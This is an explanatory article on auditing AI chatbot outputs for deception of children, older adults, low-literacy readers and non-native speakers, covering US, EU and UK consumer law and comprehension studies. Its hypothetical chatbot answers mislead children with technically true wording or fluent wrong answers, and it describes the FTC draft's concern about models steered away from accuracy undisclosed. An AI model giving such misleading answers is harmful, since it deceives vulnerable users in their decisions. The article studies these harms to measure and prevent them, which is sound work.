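# Testing whether AI outputs mislead children, older adults, low-literacy readers and non-native speakers: human panels and simulated readers

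## What deception law asks about the people a statement is aimed at

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead their customers. Courts and regulators consider how the people who receive a statement would understand it, not just whether it is literally true. A sentence that a pharmacist understands correctly can still mislead a patient. Companies now offer the public artificial intelligence (AI) systems as search tools, shop assistants, tutors and companions, which makes that understanding harder to predict. A lawyer can read an advertisement before it runs, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, for readers of every age and level of schooling.

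A *deception audit* tests whether an AI system's outputs leave readers with false beliefs that matter to their decisions. Suppose a nine-year-old asks the chatbot in a mobile game whether the treasure chests cost anything, and the chatbot answers that the game is free and that players open chests with gems. Both statements are true. A parent who has seen such games before will guess that gems cost money, but the child may well conclude that the chests are free. To judge the answer, an auditor has to decide whose reading counts and then find out how those people understand it.

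The law judges a statement by how its *target group* understands it, meaning the people the statement is aimed at or foreseeably affects. How those people understand an AI output is a question of fact, and auditors express the result as a *misled rate*: the share of readers in a stated group who come away from the output with a given false belief. To estimate that rate, an auditor can recruit a *panel*, a sample of real people who read outputs and answer questions about what they understood. The auditor can instead write a *persona prompt*, which tells a language model to answer as a described person, such as a ten-year-old or a recent immigrant with little English. A model that reads a text under such a prompt and reports what that person would understand is a *simulated reader*.

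### The American test

The standard account of the legal question in the United States is the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter that the FTC (1983), the Federal Trade Commission, sent to the chairman of a congressional committee. The FTC Act makes deceptive acts and practices unlawful without defining them, and the Commissioners drew three elements out of the decided cases:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
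2. The consumer in question is one acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is "material": it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product or service.

The first element requires only that a practice be likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that the practice actually deceived a customer, so an audit can be relevant before a system reaches the public. A text can also mislead without a false sentence, through an *implied claim*, which is a message the text conveys without stating it. The FTC's example is a Listerine label that printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line listing colds and sore throats among the mouthwash's uses. The agency found that the placement of the two phrases conveyed a claim that the mouthwash would cure, prevent or ease colds.

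The *net impression* is the overall message a reader takes from a text, including what it implies or leaves out. The FTC judges advertisements by their net impression, looking, in the words of an earlier court ruling, at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate small print or a routine disclaimer may therefore not be enough to correct a false headline or a misleading message. An auditor who checks an AI answer line by line for factual errors can miss this kind of deception, and would find no errors in the treasure-chest answer.

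The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety, or if they concern a product's purpose, efficacy or cost. The decision a claim affects need not be a purchase. One complaint the agency cites, against Volkswagen in 1982, rested on inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter. An AI assistant is in a similar position when it explains how to use something people already own.

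The audience matters to the second element. The FTC wrote in the letter's opening summary that where a practice "affects or is directed primarily to a particular group", it examines reasonableness from the perspective of that group. Later in the letter, it used narrower wording, writing that for practices "targeted to a specific audience", it determines the effect on a reasonable member of that audience. The two versions are equivalent for a toy commercial but may not be for a general-purpose chatbot. Dying patients ask such chatbots questions even though the makers don't aim them at dying patients, so the case for considering how these patients read the answers is much stronger under "affects" than under "targeted".

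The Commissioners gave four examples of such groups: children, the elderly, the terminally ill and doctors. The terminally ill might be "particularly susceptible to exaggerated cure claims". Doctors differ from the other three groups because they have specialist knowledge. The agency would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of that knowledge, so a text that leaves out a basic warning might be harmless in a medical journal but deceptive in a general magazine. The same holds for an AI tool sold to clinicians, as long as only clinicians use it.

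The FTC's position on children relied on *Ideal Toy*, a 1964 case about toy advertising. In that case, the agency adopted a hearing examiner's conclusion that false claims aimed at children exploit a group "unqualified by age or experience" to anticipate that a claim may be exaggerated or untrue. The same reasoning applies to "puffery", obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The agency generally does not pursue puffery, but this allowance depends on readers being able to recognise exaggeration, so much less puffery is harmless when the ordinary reader is six years old.

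The rule also excludes rare, unreasonable misreadings. In *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), the agency observed that a few people may believe all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark, but that an American baker who uses the name is not committing legal deception. A seller is not liable merely because a claim will be "unreasonably misunderstood by an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the people it addresses. Because the segment is a share of that audience, a belief that is rare among adults can still count as common in an audit of claims aimed at children. An audit's misled rate does not decide a case by itself, since the misreading must also be reasonable for a member of the group. It need not be the majority's reading. A material practice that misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive, though the FTC attached no number to that phrase.

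The FTC often determines what an advertisement conveys by reading it. Where that is not enough, it accepts expert opinion, consumer testimony, copy tests (experiments in which people read an advertisement and answer questions about it), surveys, "or any other reliable evidence of consumer interpretation". In *Leonard Porter*, a case about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska, the Commissioners dismissed the complaint because their staff had not shown that buyers thought the goods were handmade by Alaska natives. They added that the proof need not be elaborate, but that some outside evidence was required. A human panel fits the FTC's list. A simulated reader could qualify only as "other reliable evidence", so it would have to be shown to be reliable.

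### The European test

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts measure a practice against the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. In two situations, Article 5 uses the average member of a particular group instead. Article 5(2)(b) applies when a trader directs a practice at a group. Article 5(3) protects a "clearly identifiable group" of consumers who are particularly vulnerable to a practice or product because of their "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and can apply even if the trader had no group in mind.

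The legal scholar Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, sets out several conditions that must all be met before Article 5(3) applies. The practice must be likely to substantially distort the economic behaviour of the vulnerable group only; if it would also mislead the average consumer, the ordinary test already covers it. The trader must also reasonably be able to expect this effect, whether or not they intend it. Normal advertising exaggeration remains lawful. According to Ondrejová, the Court of Justice assumes that even a vulnerable consumer who reads the slogan "eat your apples" will not conclude that doctors have become unnecessary.

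An audit can weaken a company's defense on foreseeability. A company that has never tested its chatbot on children can argue that it could not have expected them to misread an answer, but that argument fails once a company has measured a high misled rate among ten-year-olds and released the system anyway.

The phrase "clearly identifiable" raises a more practical problem. Ondrejová doubts that the groups have clear boundaries, since nobody can say exactly when old age begins, and a chocolate advertisement with cartoon characters may be aimed at children or at anyone who likes chocolate. An auditor has to set these boundaries before measuring anything, and the misled rate for "older adults" can change a good deal depending on whether the group starts at 60 or 80.

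European and American practice differ most in how they treat numbers. Ondrejová explains that EU courts ask whether a practice would affect or deceive the model consumer, not how many consumers it influences, and that judges decide that consumer's qualities as a question of law. A regional court in Prague held that direct proof is impossible in principle because the average consumer is not an actual person, though evidence that a practice deceived specific consumers may support the court's inference. A misled rate is therefore closer to the legal question in the United States than in the EU. It can still be useful in Europe, because the Court of Justice accepted in its 2024 *Compass Banca* ruling that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions, provided that the distortion is duly established in the particular situation, and an experiment with real readers is one way to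 establish it.

A regulation may soon replace the directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the directive and move its substance, including the general clause and the rules on misleading actions and omissions, into law that applies directly in every member state. The proposal would keep the group test but change its list. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new Article 5(3) replaces infirmity with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

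That last phrase comes from the directive's rules on aggressive selling. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) paraphrases it as vulnerability "due to personal circumstances", which makes the extension sound broader than the original wording allows. That wording would easily cover a recent bereavement, a frightening diagnosis or a debt crisis, but lesser difficulties would have to be grave enough to qualify. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, its rules would apply 12 months after entry into force.

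Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if their aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it leaves most answers that are only misleading to consumer law.

### Readers whom the texts do not name

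The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the European rule in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024), the fifth text compared here. None of the five mentions people who read poorly or in a second language.

| Text | Groups or causes of vulnerability in the wording | Wording that could reach poor readers and non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, statement of 1983 | Children, the elderly, the terminally ill; in the other direction, well-educated groups such as doctors | The groups are "merely examples" |
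| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 5(3) | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | "Credulity", or Article 5(2)(b) where a trader addresses such a group |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 5(3) | Disability, age, credulity, grave misfortune or circumstance | "Circumstance", if grave enough to impair judgment |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation | "Social or economic situation" |
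| *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* | Age, physical or mental health, credulity, the circumstances people are in | "Circumstances", in a list that is expressly open |

US law offers the plainest way to treat low-literacy readers and non-native speakers as a special audience. The FTC wrote in a note to its 1983 letter that whether "any other subgroup of the population" counts as a special audience depends on the facts of the claim or practice. The letter also cites *Horizon*, a land-sales case in which the agency weighed the seller's statements in light of the "sophistication and understanding" of the people they were directed to. Both passages fit adults who struggle to read and fluent readers of Vietnamese who struggle to read English. An auditor has to show that such people are a real part of the audience for the output in question.

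EU law requires separate treatment of the two groups. The ordinary test gives non-native speakers some help, because it takes linguistic factors into account when defining the average consumer. Article 5(2)(b) helps more where it applies. If a company sells a chatbot to newcomers as a guide to renting a flat, the chatbot is judged by its effect on the average newcomer, and nobody has to prove vulnerability. If a service addresses the general public, the case must rely on Article 5(3), which lists infirmity, age and credulity. That list fits non-native speakers poorly, since a person can have weak German without being credulous. Ondrejová counts lack of knowledge of the language among the external causes of consumer vulnerability. This is a scholar's reading, but the directive's recital 19 gives it some support by introducing the same three traits with "such as", which suggests that the list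 is not exhaustive.

Ondrejová's list of external causes also includes lack of education, with the same reservation, which is relevant to people who read poorly. The proposed change from "infirmity" to "disability" would cover a reader with dyslexia more naturally, but it would not help someone who left school at twelve. The new clause on grave circumstances may not cover poor readers or non-native speakers, because it concerns impaired judgment, while limited literacy or a second language impairs comprehension and leaves judgment intact. A court could decide that impaired comprehension leads to impaired judgment. Until one does, the British wording is broader, since it requires only that a group be vulnerable because of its members' circumstances.

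These routes may be easier to use for chatbots than they were for printed advertisements. The publisher of a poster cannot know who is looking at it, but people often reveal their age, an illness or a limited command of the language within a few messages to a chatbot. The provider then has difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen such a reader.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

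The FTC has begun to apply its 1983 test to AI outputs. On 1 July 2026 it released a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as an example.

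The FTC's theory is that AI companies have for years led the public to expect the best and most accurate answer that technology and resources allow, so a company may have deceived users if it steers its model away from a correct answer in favour of some other objective without telling them. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) gives the draft's example of a model trained to alter factual answers to correct what its developers regard as historical injustices. Hallucinations, which are false outputs that result from a model's technical limits, do not by themselves raise a concern. To show how far people rely on these systems, the agency cites data that consumers accept AI outputs without independent checking more than 90% of the time, as reported in Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026).

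The draft covers much less than a deception audit would measure. Under the 1983 test, a seller who misleads reasonable customers is not excused because the mistake was honest. Under the draft, a finding that an answer misleads 45% of older readers would prove little unless someone also showed that the company chose to put another objective ahead of accuracy and did not disclose it.

The draft is more useful to auditors on disclosure. A company may pursue other objectives if it says so clearly and conspicuously, and a line in the terms of service is not enough. According to Mondaq, the notice must be prominent enough to change the impression a consumer would otherwise take away, and it must be more visible the further the system departs from what users expect. A panel can test whether a notice changes the impression of a twelve-year-old, or of someone who reads slowly and skips official-looking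 text.

Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls the draft a fairly aggressive theory of regulating AI models and argues that it makes no meaningful case for overriding state laws, which was the purpose of the order behind it. Colorado has meanwhile repealed and replaced the law in question. The draft has no binding force. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the official record still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date. News coverage since mid-October shows no sign of a final version.

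### Why each group needs its own estimate

Suppose that 10% of the people who read a certain answer belong to a vulnerable group, and that the answer misleads 45% of them. It misleads 5% of everyone else. The misled rate for the whole audience is then

0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% + 4.5% = 9%.

An auditor who reports only the 9% describes neither population, because that figure is nearly twice the rate among ordinary readers and a fifth of the rate in the group. In a panel of 400 people drawn from the whole audience, 40 would belong to the group. Of those, 18 would be misled, as would 18 of the other 360, so a tenth of the readers would account for half of the false beliefs. The auditor can't work out the group's rate from the pooled rate alone. With a group of this size, the pooled rate could be 9% whether nobody in the group is misled or 90% are.

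The pooled rate can also make a rewrite look like a large improvement when it doesn't help the group. If the company rewrites the answer so that only 1% of ordinary readers misunderstand it, but the rate in the group stays at 45%, the pooled rate still falls from 9% to 5.4%. If the law judges the answer by how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, the rewrite hasn't improved the company's position.

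Separate estimates cost more because the groups that matter most here are often small and hard to recruit, which is why simulated readers are attractive. Researchers also build two related kinds of simulation. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system, which lets an auditor study whole dialogues. A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers to predict that person's new ones.

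*Over-comprehension*, which some authors call "superhuman bias", is the tendency of a simulated reader to understand more than the people it stands for. In the worked example, if over-comprehension meant that simulated members of the group were misled only 10% of the time, the auditor would compute a pooled rate of 5.5% and, worse, would find the group hardly different from anyone else. The simulation might still correctly identify which answers mislead the group most. Researchers check this with an *item correlation*, which measures how closely the questions or statements that are hard for simulated readers match those that are hard for real ones. A high item correlation would help an auditor decide which of a thousand answers to look at first, but the auditor still would not know whether the worst of them misleads 10% of the group or 45%.

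## Experiments on what children understand from advertisements and chatbots

Psychologists have studied what children understand from advertisements since the late 1960s, when the concern was television. They showed children a commercial, asked what the children now believed, and compared the answers between ages or between versions of the wording. An audit of AI outputs for children would use much the same experiment. The television research is extensive and mostly consistent, but research on children and chatbots is only a few years old, often relies on small samples, and seldom measures whether a child formed a false belief.

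### Disclaimers in television commercials

Toy commercials often carry a *disclaimer*, a short line such as "batteries not included" that qualifies what the pictures suggest. In 1977 Liebert, Sprafkin and colleagues tested two wordings of one disclaimer on children from kindergarten to second grade, who are about five to eight years old. Fewer than one in four children understood the standard wording, "some assembly required", and more than twice that share understood "you have to put it together", according to a review for the American Psychological Association, *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004).

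Plain wording more than doubled the share of children who understood the disclaimer, but that share started below a quarter and may still have been little more than half. The experiment tested whether children could explain the disclaimer, which is slightly different from whether they were misled. A child who cannot explain "some assembly required" may still know from an older brother's toys that such things come in pieces, or may have no belief about it at all. To measure how many children are misled, an auditor has to ask them what they expect to find in the box.

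The cereal disclaimer "part of a balanced breakfast" comes closer to deception. Palmer and McDowell found in 1981 that most children under seven did not know what a balanced breakfast was. According to Wilcox and colleagues, the disclaimer, which advertisers added in response to criticism, leaves many of them with the false belief that cereal alone is enough for a meal.

*Children and television advertisement disclaimers* (DesRoches, 1999) tested preschool children with disclaimers that varied in how explicit they were. It took account of how well the children already knew the products and how closely they attended. The wording affected whether the children paid attention, but simpler wording did not guarantee that they understood, and their level of cognitive development mattered more. These children were younger than the ones Liebert and colleagues tested, which may explain why the results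 differed. A four-year-old can know every word in a sentence and still fail to connect it with the toy on the screen. A rewrite that works for eight-year-olds therefore needs a separate test on younger children.

### Recognising an advertisement and its purpose

Adults discount the claims in a commercial because they know a seller made it. Children learn this in stages, and the age at which they seem to know it depends on what researchers ask them to do. Wilcox and colleagues cover the television studies, and the FTC staff paper *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023) covers later work on online advertising.

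| What the children had to do | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a commercial from the programme around it | Most can from about age 4–5 | Wilcox and colleagues |
| Pick one of two pictures to show what a commercial wanted them to do | About 80% of children aged 3–6 picked the "right" one | Wilcox and colleagues |
| Show that they understood a commercial's intent to persuade | Most cannot before age 7–8; in a 2002 study, fewer than half of 8-year-olds could | Wilcox and colleagues |
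| Identify an influencer's advertisement or an "unboxing" video as advertising | Fewer than half of children aged 5–11 could | FTC |

The picture test is the outlier. Donahue, Henke and Donahue designed it in 1980 because some researchers suspected that young children understood commercials but couldn't put their understanding into words. One picture showed a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket, and the other showed a child watching television. A child who guessed had an even chance of being right, so if 60% of the children knew the answer and the rest guessed, 80% would choose correctly. Some children may also have picked the supermarket picture because it showed the product. Several researchers tried to reproduce the result and failed.

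Wilcox and colleagues also distinguish knowing that a commercial wants to sell something from knowing that its claims are biased. A six-year-old may say "they want me to buy it" and still believe every word. Many studies tested only the first kind of knowledge. A 1997 meta-analysis of 23 studies covering both kinds of knowledge found a moderate correlation of 0.37 between age and understanding. Children who watch a lot of television recognise persuasive intent no better than others their age.

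Age is a rough guide to how a child reasons. Ward and Wackman interviewed children aged 5 to 12 in 1973 and sorted them by cognitive level. The lowest group included 53% of the five- and six-year-olds and 41% of the seven- and eight-year-olds. Children in that group had a poor understanding of the purpose of commercials, which an average for all eight-year-olds would hide.

*Study says kids aren't fooled by ads* (Kidscreen, 1996) describes a British study that seems to contradict this research. The study, done for the Independent Television Commission, then a UK broadcasting regulator, concluded that television advertising very rarely misleads children. Children aged four to nine watched American commercials for toys they had never seen and answered questions about them. Older children in particular could separate the real product from the fantasy around it, though the younger preschoolers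 were an exception. Both findings can be true, because a child can know that a toy robot will not really fly without knowing why the commercial shows it flying. The British study is closer to a deception audit, because the age at which children understand persuasive intent shows when they gain a defence against misleading claims but is little guide to how often a given claim misleads them.

Blades, Oates and Li found that British and Chinese children aged 6 to 12 recognised advertisements better on television than on the internet (reported in Vanwesenbeeck, Opree and Smits, 2017). In the study of influencer and unboxing videos, more children recognised the advertising when cues such as a skip button or a disclosure were prominent. A chatbot's product recommendation may lack such cues, because it appears in the middle of an answer, in the same tone and typeface as the rest.

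The wording of a disclosure still matters for teenagers. In another experiment that the FTC's staff describe, children aged 12 to 14 watched a sponsored influencer video. Some saw a disclosure that someone was paying the influencer to promote the product, while others saw a longer version which added that the purpose was "to make you like" it. Children who saw the shorter version were significantly less likely to recognise the advertising and understand its intent. The staff add that much of this research leaves out neurodivergent children, and about 15% of American children receive special education.

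### Whether children take a chatbot for a person

Most school-age children know that a chatbot is not alive, but many think it has some kind of mind. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested 37 children aged 6 to 10 over video calls. They introduced a "SmartBot" and a teacher, showed the bot writing a story and making a picture, and later asked yes-or-no questions about the bot and the teacher. All but two children said the bot was not alive. Eighteen said it could think for itself, and eight said it always gave correct information. Most of the families earned more than $100,000 a year, so the figures may not hold for other children.

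The same children judged whether the bot or the teacher had produced each of a series of texts and images. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while a comparison group of 49 adults was right 59% of the time. On the short texts, the children scored 47%. They tended to credit the teacher, even though the researchers had told them that exactly half the items came from the bot. Knowing that a bot is a machine evidently does not help children recognise its output.

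In a larger survey, the age trend depended on the question asked. Andries and Robertson surveyed 166 Scottish children aged 6 to 11 about smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa. Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings* reports that 1% called the devices human and about 80% called them AI. Just under a third thought the speakers could think for themselves to some extent, and another 40% said "maybe". Asked whether it would be wrong to throw away a broken Alexa, 68% of eight-year-olds and 37% of eleven-year-olds said yes. Asked whether Alexa would feel left out of a conversation, 38% of eight-year-olds and 73% of eleven-year-olds said yes. Answers to the first question suggest that children treat the device less like a person as they get older, while answers to the second suggest the opposite. Some children may have said yes to the first question simply because they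 dislike waste.

More alarming accounts rest on weaker evidence. The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle has interviewed parents whose children are convinced that a person is inside the computer or phone, according to TechCentral.ie's *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*. Such interviews show that some parents see this belief in their children, but they can't show how common it is. Children may also shift between views, so a single yes-or-no question may capture only what a child thinks at that moment. ConsumerAffairs' *Study shows kids treat AI toys like friends* describes an observational study of eight children aged 6 to 11, who sometimes treated AI plush toys as companions and sometimes experimented on them as machines.

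### Confident wrong answers

The most direct experiment would give some children a chatbot's correct answer and others a fluent wrong one, then ask both groups what is true. Few published studies do this. In *Children’s Trust in AI Chatbots*, Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) planned to have 216 children aged 7 to 14 judge a human's or a chatbot's answers to health questions. They had not begun collecting data when they presented the design.

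*AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes earlier observational research in which middle-school students found an inaccurate ChatGPT answer to a technical question convincing because the text was clearly organised. Children also trusted its breakdown of a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical, although the result was wrong. These cases suggest that children can mistake clear presentation for accuracy, but they do not show how often this happens. Reading difficulty may add to the problem. The review *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025) cites an estimate that chatbot answers suit the reading skills of seventh graders, about twelve years old, and are too hard for fourth graders.

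In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some called a bot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do, even when they had designed it to give wrong answers. The younger group, aged 8 to 13, set their bots to sound more confident, while the older group set theirs to be more open about their limits. The two groups worked in different settings, so age may not explain the difference. If an auditor asks a nine-year-old "do you trust it?", a yes could mean only that the bot works as intended.

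Children appear less gullible in controlled experiments with robots. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, 168 children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game with a human or a robot that first gave right answers and then wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children and a separate group of 168 adults did, and errors made them even more sceptical. Even children aged three to five consider an informant's past accuracy, though the younger ones trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*. In another experiment, which used online videos, however, children trusted a robot over a human, according to PsyPost's *young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*.

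These results may not carry over to chatbots. In the word game, the partner reacted after each answer, and the reaction to a wrong answer showed whether it was an accident or deliberately unhelpful. A chatbot that gives a nine-year-old the wrong dose of a medicine sounds the same as one that gives the right dose. Children also seem to favour speakers who offer them something new. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character made statements that were true by definition and taught nothing, while another gave information that the children could not check. By age five, the children consistently preferred to learn from the second. A chatbot that invents a precise answer might therefore appeal to young children more than one that admits it doesn't know, though the experiment did not test chatbots.

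### Notices that say "this is AI"

There is little evidence on whether young children understand such a notice. The nearest evidence concerns young adolescents. In *I am here for you* (2025), they and their parents compared a warm, "relational" chatbot with one that was "transparent" about being an AI. Both chatbots gave support with an everyday problem between friends. The adolescents found the relational version more human-like and more trustworthy, but judged both about equally helpful. Parents were more likely than adolescents to prefer the transparent one. The comparison shows that how a chatbot describes itself changes how young people see it. It measured impressions and preferences, so it can't show whether the transparent version corrected a false belief.

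A child can understand an AI notice and still learn nothing useful from it. Most of the Scottish children already called their smart speakers AI, yet many still thought the speakers could or might think for themselves. The useful information is what the label implies, such as that an answer may be wrong or that a company is paying for a recommendation. The influencer experiment with 12- to 14-year-olds supports spelling this out. FTC staff warn that advertising disclosures are unlikely to work for younger children. An auditor can test an AI notice by showing it to half the children and asking all of them whether what the chatbot told them could be wrong.

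### How to question a child

Asking children whether they understood an answer is a poor test because a child who has misread it usually believes they understood it. Langer and colleagues asked children how sure they were about eight of their choices, one for each combination of content type and source. Confidence tracked accuracy for only two of the eight, human-made photographs of objects and human-made photographs of faces. The children were judging who made something, so this is indirect evidence on comprehension, but it gives no reason to rely on children's own reports.

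*Free recall* means asking children to say in their own words what the chatbot said. It doesn't suggest an answer, and it can reveal misreadings the auditor never thought of. But it underestimates children who understand more than they can express, and a child may repeat "some assembly required" word for word without knowing what it means.

Children can choose between pictures without having to explain their answer. The problems with the supermarket experiment show that the task needs more than two options and that the product should appear in all of them. In *The Child's Understanding of Promotional Communication*, Young (2000) used a more demanding choice. He showed commercials with different endings to children aged four to nine and asked which ending should go on television, so the children had to apply what they knew about advertising without describing it.

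*Behavioural measures* record what a child does. In *Children's Television Advertising and Brand Choice* (1977), researchers randomly assigned children aged six to eight to watch a programme containing either a commercial for an unknown brand or a control advertisement. The commercial significantly influenced which brand the children then chose. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) measured whether children aged three to six would leave with a stranger who gave them accurate or inaccurate information, and how long they hesitated. Behavioural measures can show that a message affects decisions, but not why. A child may choose a brand for its cheerful music without believing anything false about it, so an audit also needs a question about belief.

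Even closely related measures can give different results for children of the same age. In the experiment with the uninformative speaker, some measures detected the children's preference at age four, but not all of them did until age five. An audit report that gives a misled rate for "five-year-olds" should therefore name the task that produced it.

### A test for eight-year-olds

Suppose a child asks the chatbot in a mobile game, "Can I have the dragon?" The chatbot replies, "Yes, you can add the dragon to your team for free, subject to renewal charges after seven days." The auditor wants to know whether this reply leads children to believe that nobody will ever have to pay. The auditor writes two more versions of the reply and, once parents have consented, randomly assigns each child to one of the three.

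| Version | Text after "Yes, you can add the dragon to your team for free" | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ", subject to renewal charges after seven days." | Gives the misled rate of the real answer |
| Control | No further text | Shows what children believe without the qualifying clause |
| Plain | ", but after seven days someone has to pay money to keep it." | Shows whether clearer wording would help |

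The session could run as follows:

1. The child practises with the picture cards on an unrelated story, so that the auditor knows the child can use them.
2. The child sees the answer as it would appear in the game. Langer and colleagues played their texts aloud to even out differences in reading. If the real game only displays text, the auditor should not do this, because poor reading is one of the ways the answer could mislead.
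3. The auditor asks, "What did the chatbot tell you about the dragon?" and writes down the reply without correcting it.
4. The auditor says that a girl called Mia adds the dragon today and keeps it for two weeks, and asks what happens. Three cards show Mia, the dragon and a purse. The purse opens today on one card, opens next week on another, and never opens on the third. A fourth card with a question mark means "the chatbot didn't say". The order of the cards varies from child to child.
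5. The child gets ten tokens to spend in the game and learns that any left over will buy stickers. He or she decides whether to add the dragon and puts aside any tokens it will need later.

The misled rate is the share of children who pick the card on which the purse never opens. The tokens help show whether children act on that false belief. A child who picks that card and puts no tokens aside has acted on it. If more children take the dragon in the control version than in the plain version, the missing information affects their choice.

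With invented figures, suppose 100 children see each version, and 80 choose the "nobody pays" card after the control version, 70 after the original and 30 after the plain one. The original answer would have a misled rate of 70%. Its qualifying clause would have had little effect, since a gap of ten children between groups of this size could easily be chance. The gap of 40 between the original and the plain version is far too large to be chance, so the company could no longer say that eight-year-olds are too young to understand the charge. Some of the 30 may have guessed, because a child who picks at random will choose that card a quarter of the time.

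## Experiments with older adults, low-literacy readers, non-native speakers and specialized audiences

Adults can handle longer texts and harder questions than eight-year-olds can, so researchers can measure their misunderstandings more exactly. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have compared how younger and older adults understand advertisements, and the US drug regulator has a standard method for testing whether people who read poorly understand labels. Less of this work covers people with limited English, because large comprehension studies often screen them out.

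### Older adults and misleading advertisements

*The Cognitive Processing of Misleading Advertising in Young and Old Adults* (Gaeth and Heath, 1987) reports three experiments. When people judged advertisements from memory, misleading techniques worked equally well on young and older adults. When people could look at the advertisement while answering, the techniques worked less well on the young adults. In the third experiment, training made both groups less susceptible but made the young adults worse at telling misleading claims from honest ones, possibly because they had become suspicious of everything.

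It seems odd that the age gap appeared only when readers could still see the text. Younger readers probably make better use of a text they can check, while readers of all ages rely on a rough impression once it is gone. The condition with the age gap is closer to chatbot use, because a chatbot's answer usually stays on the screen. The memory condition is closer to using a smart speaker, since people have to remember what it said.

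Alberts and Castel (2025), in *Memory for Free*, also found no age difference in memory. For 30 seconds, 125 adults aged 18 to 35 and 126 adults aged 60 to 92 viewed an advertisement for a complimentary sample. One version used the word "free" three times. The other used seven phrases with a similar meaning, such as "no cost to you", but never the word itself. Of those who saw the second version, 72% of the young adults and 76% of the older ones recalled seeing "free" at least once. Both age groups made the same mistake in a second experiment with no time limit.

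These figures don't show how many people were misled. Someone who reads "complimentary" and remembers "free" has understood the offer, and is misled only if the sample comes with conditions that the word "free" hides. The question may have inflated the figures, because "How many times did the passage mention the word 'free'?" implies that the word appeared. Alberts and Castel also excluded 92 of their 343 recruits for missing or nonsensical answers, and some of those people may have been the most confused.

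The researchers expected older adults to be more willing than young adults to give personal information for the sample. But among people who saw the version without "free", young adults were more willing. Alberts and Castel suggest that older adults may have found the advertisement "scam-like". A false memory can therefore be equally common in two groups but lead to different decisions, which is a reason to measure both memories and decisions.

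Whether a text misleads older readers can depend on its topic as well as its wording. Yu, Peng and Yan (2021), in *Effects of age on memory for pragmatic implications in advertising*, tracked people's eye movements as they read advertisements that implied more than they stated. Advertisements for health products misled older readers more often than other advertisements did, while younger readers showed no such difference. An auditor who measures how often shopping answers mislead older adults should not assume the same rate for medical answers.

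### Warnings that people later remember as true

A chatbot often repeats a myth to correct it. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) studied how well people remember such corrections over time. They showed 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86 a series of health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times, always with the same label. Either half an hour or three days later, participants saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and marked each as true, false or new.

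The researchers used only true claims to avoid teaching anyone false medical information. They chose claims that were not obviously true or false to either age group and rotated the labels, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the results.

| Share of claims labelled "false" that people later called true | Labelled once | Labelled three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, after 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
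| Older adults, after 3 days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, after 3 days | 24% | 14% |

Repeatedly warning older adults that a claim was false helped them half an hour later but harmed them after three days. Skurnik and colleagues' explanation is that each repetition makes the claim more familiar and strengthens the memory of the warning, but in older adults the memory of the warning fades faster. The claim still feels familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims.

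A second experiment produced a similar effect within 20 minutes. Some participants saw claims twice with question marks beside them and learned only at the third showing that they were false. The older adults among them later called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen only once. A chatbot that discusses a rumour for two paragraphs before rejecting it presents the information in much the same order.

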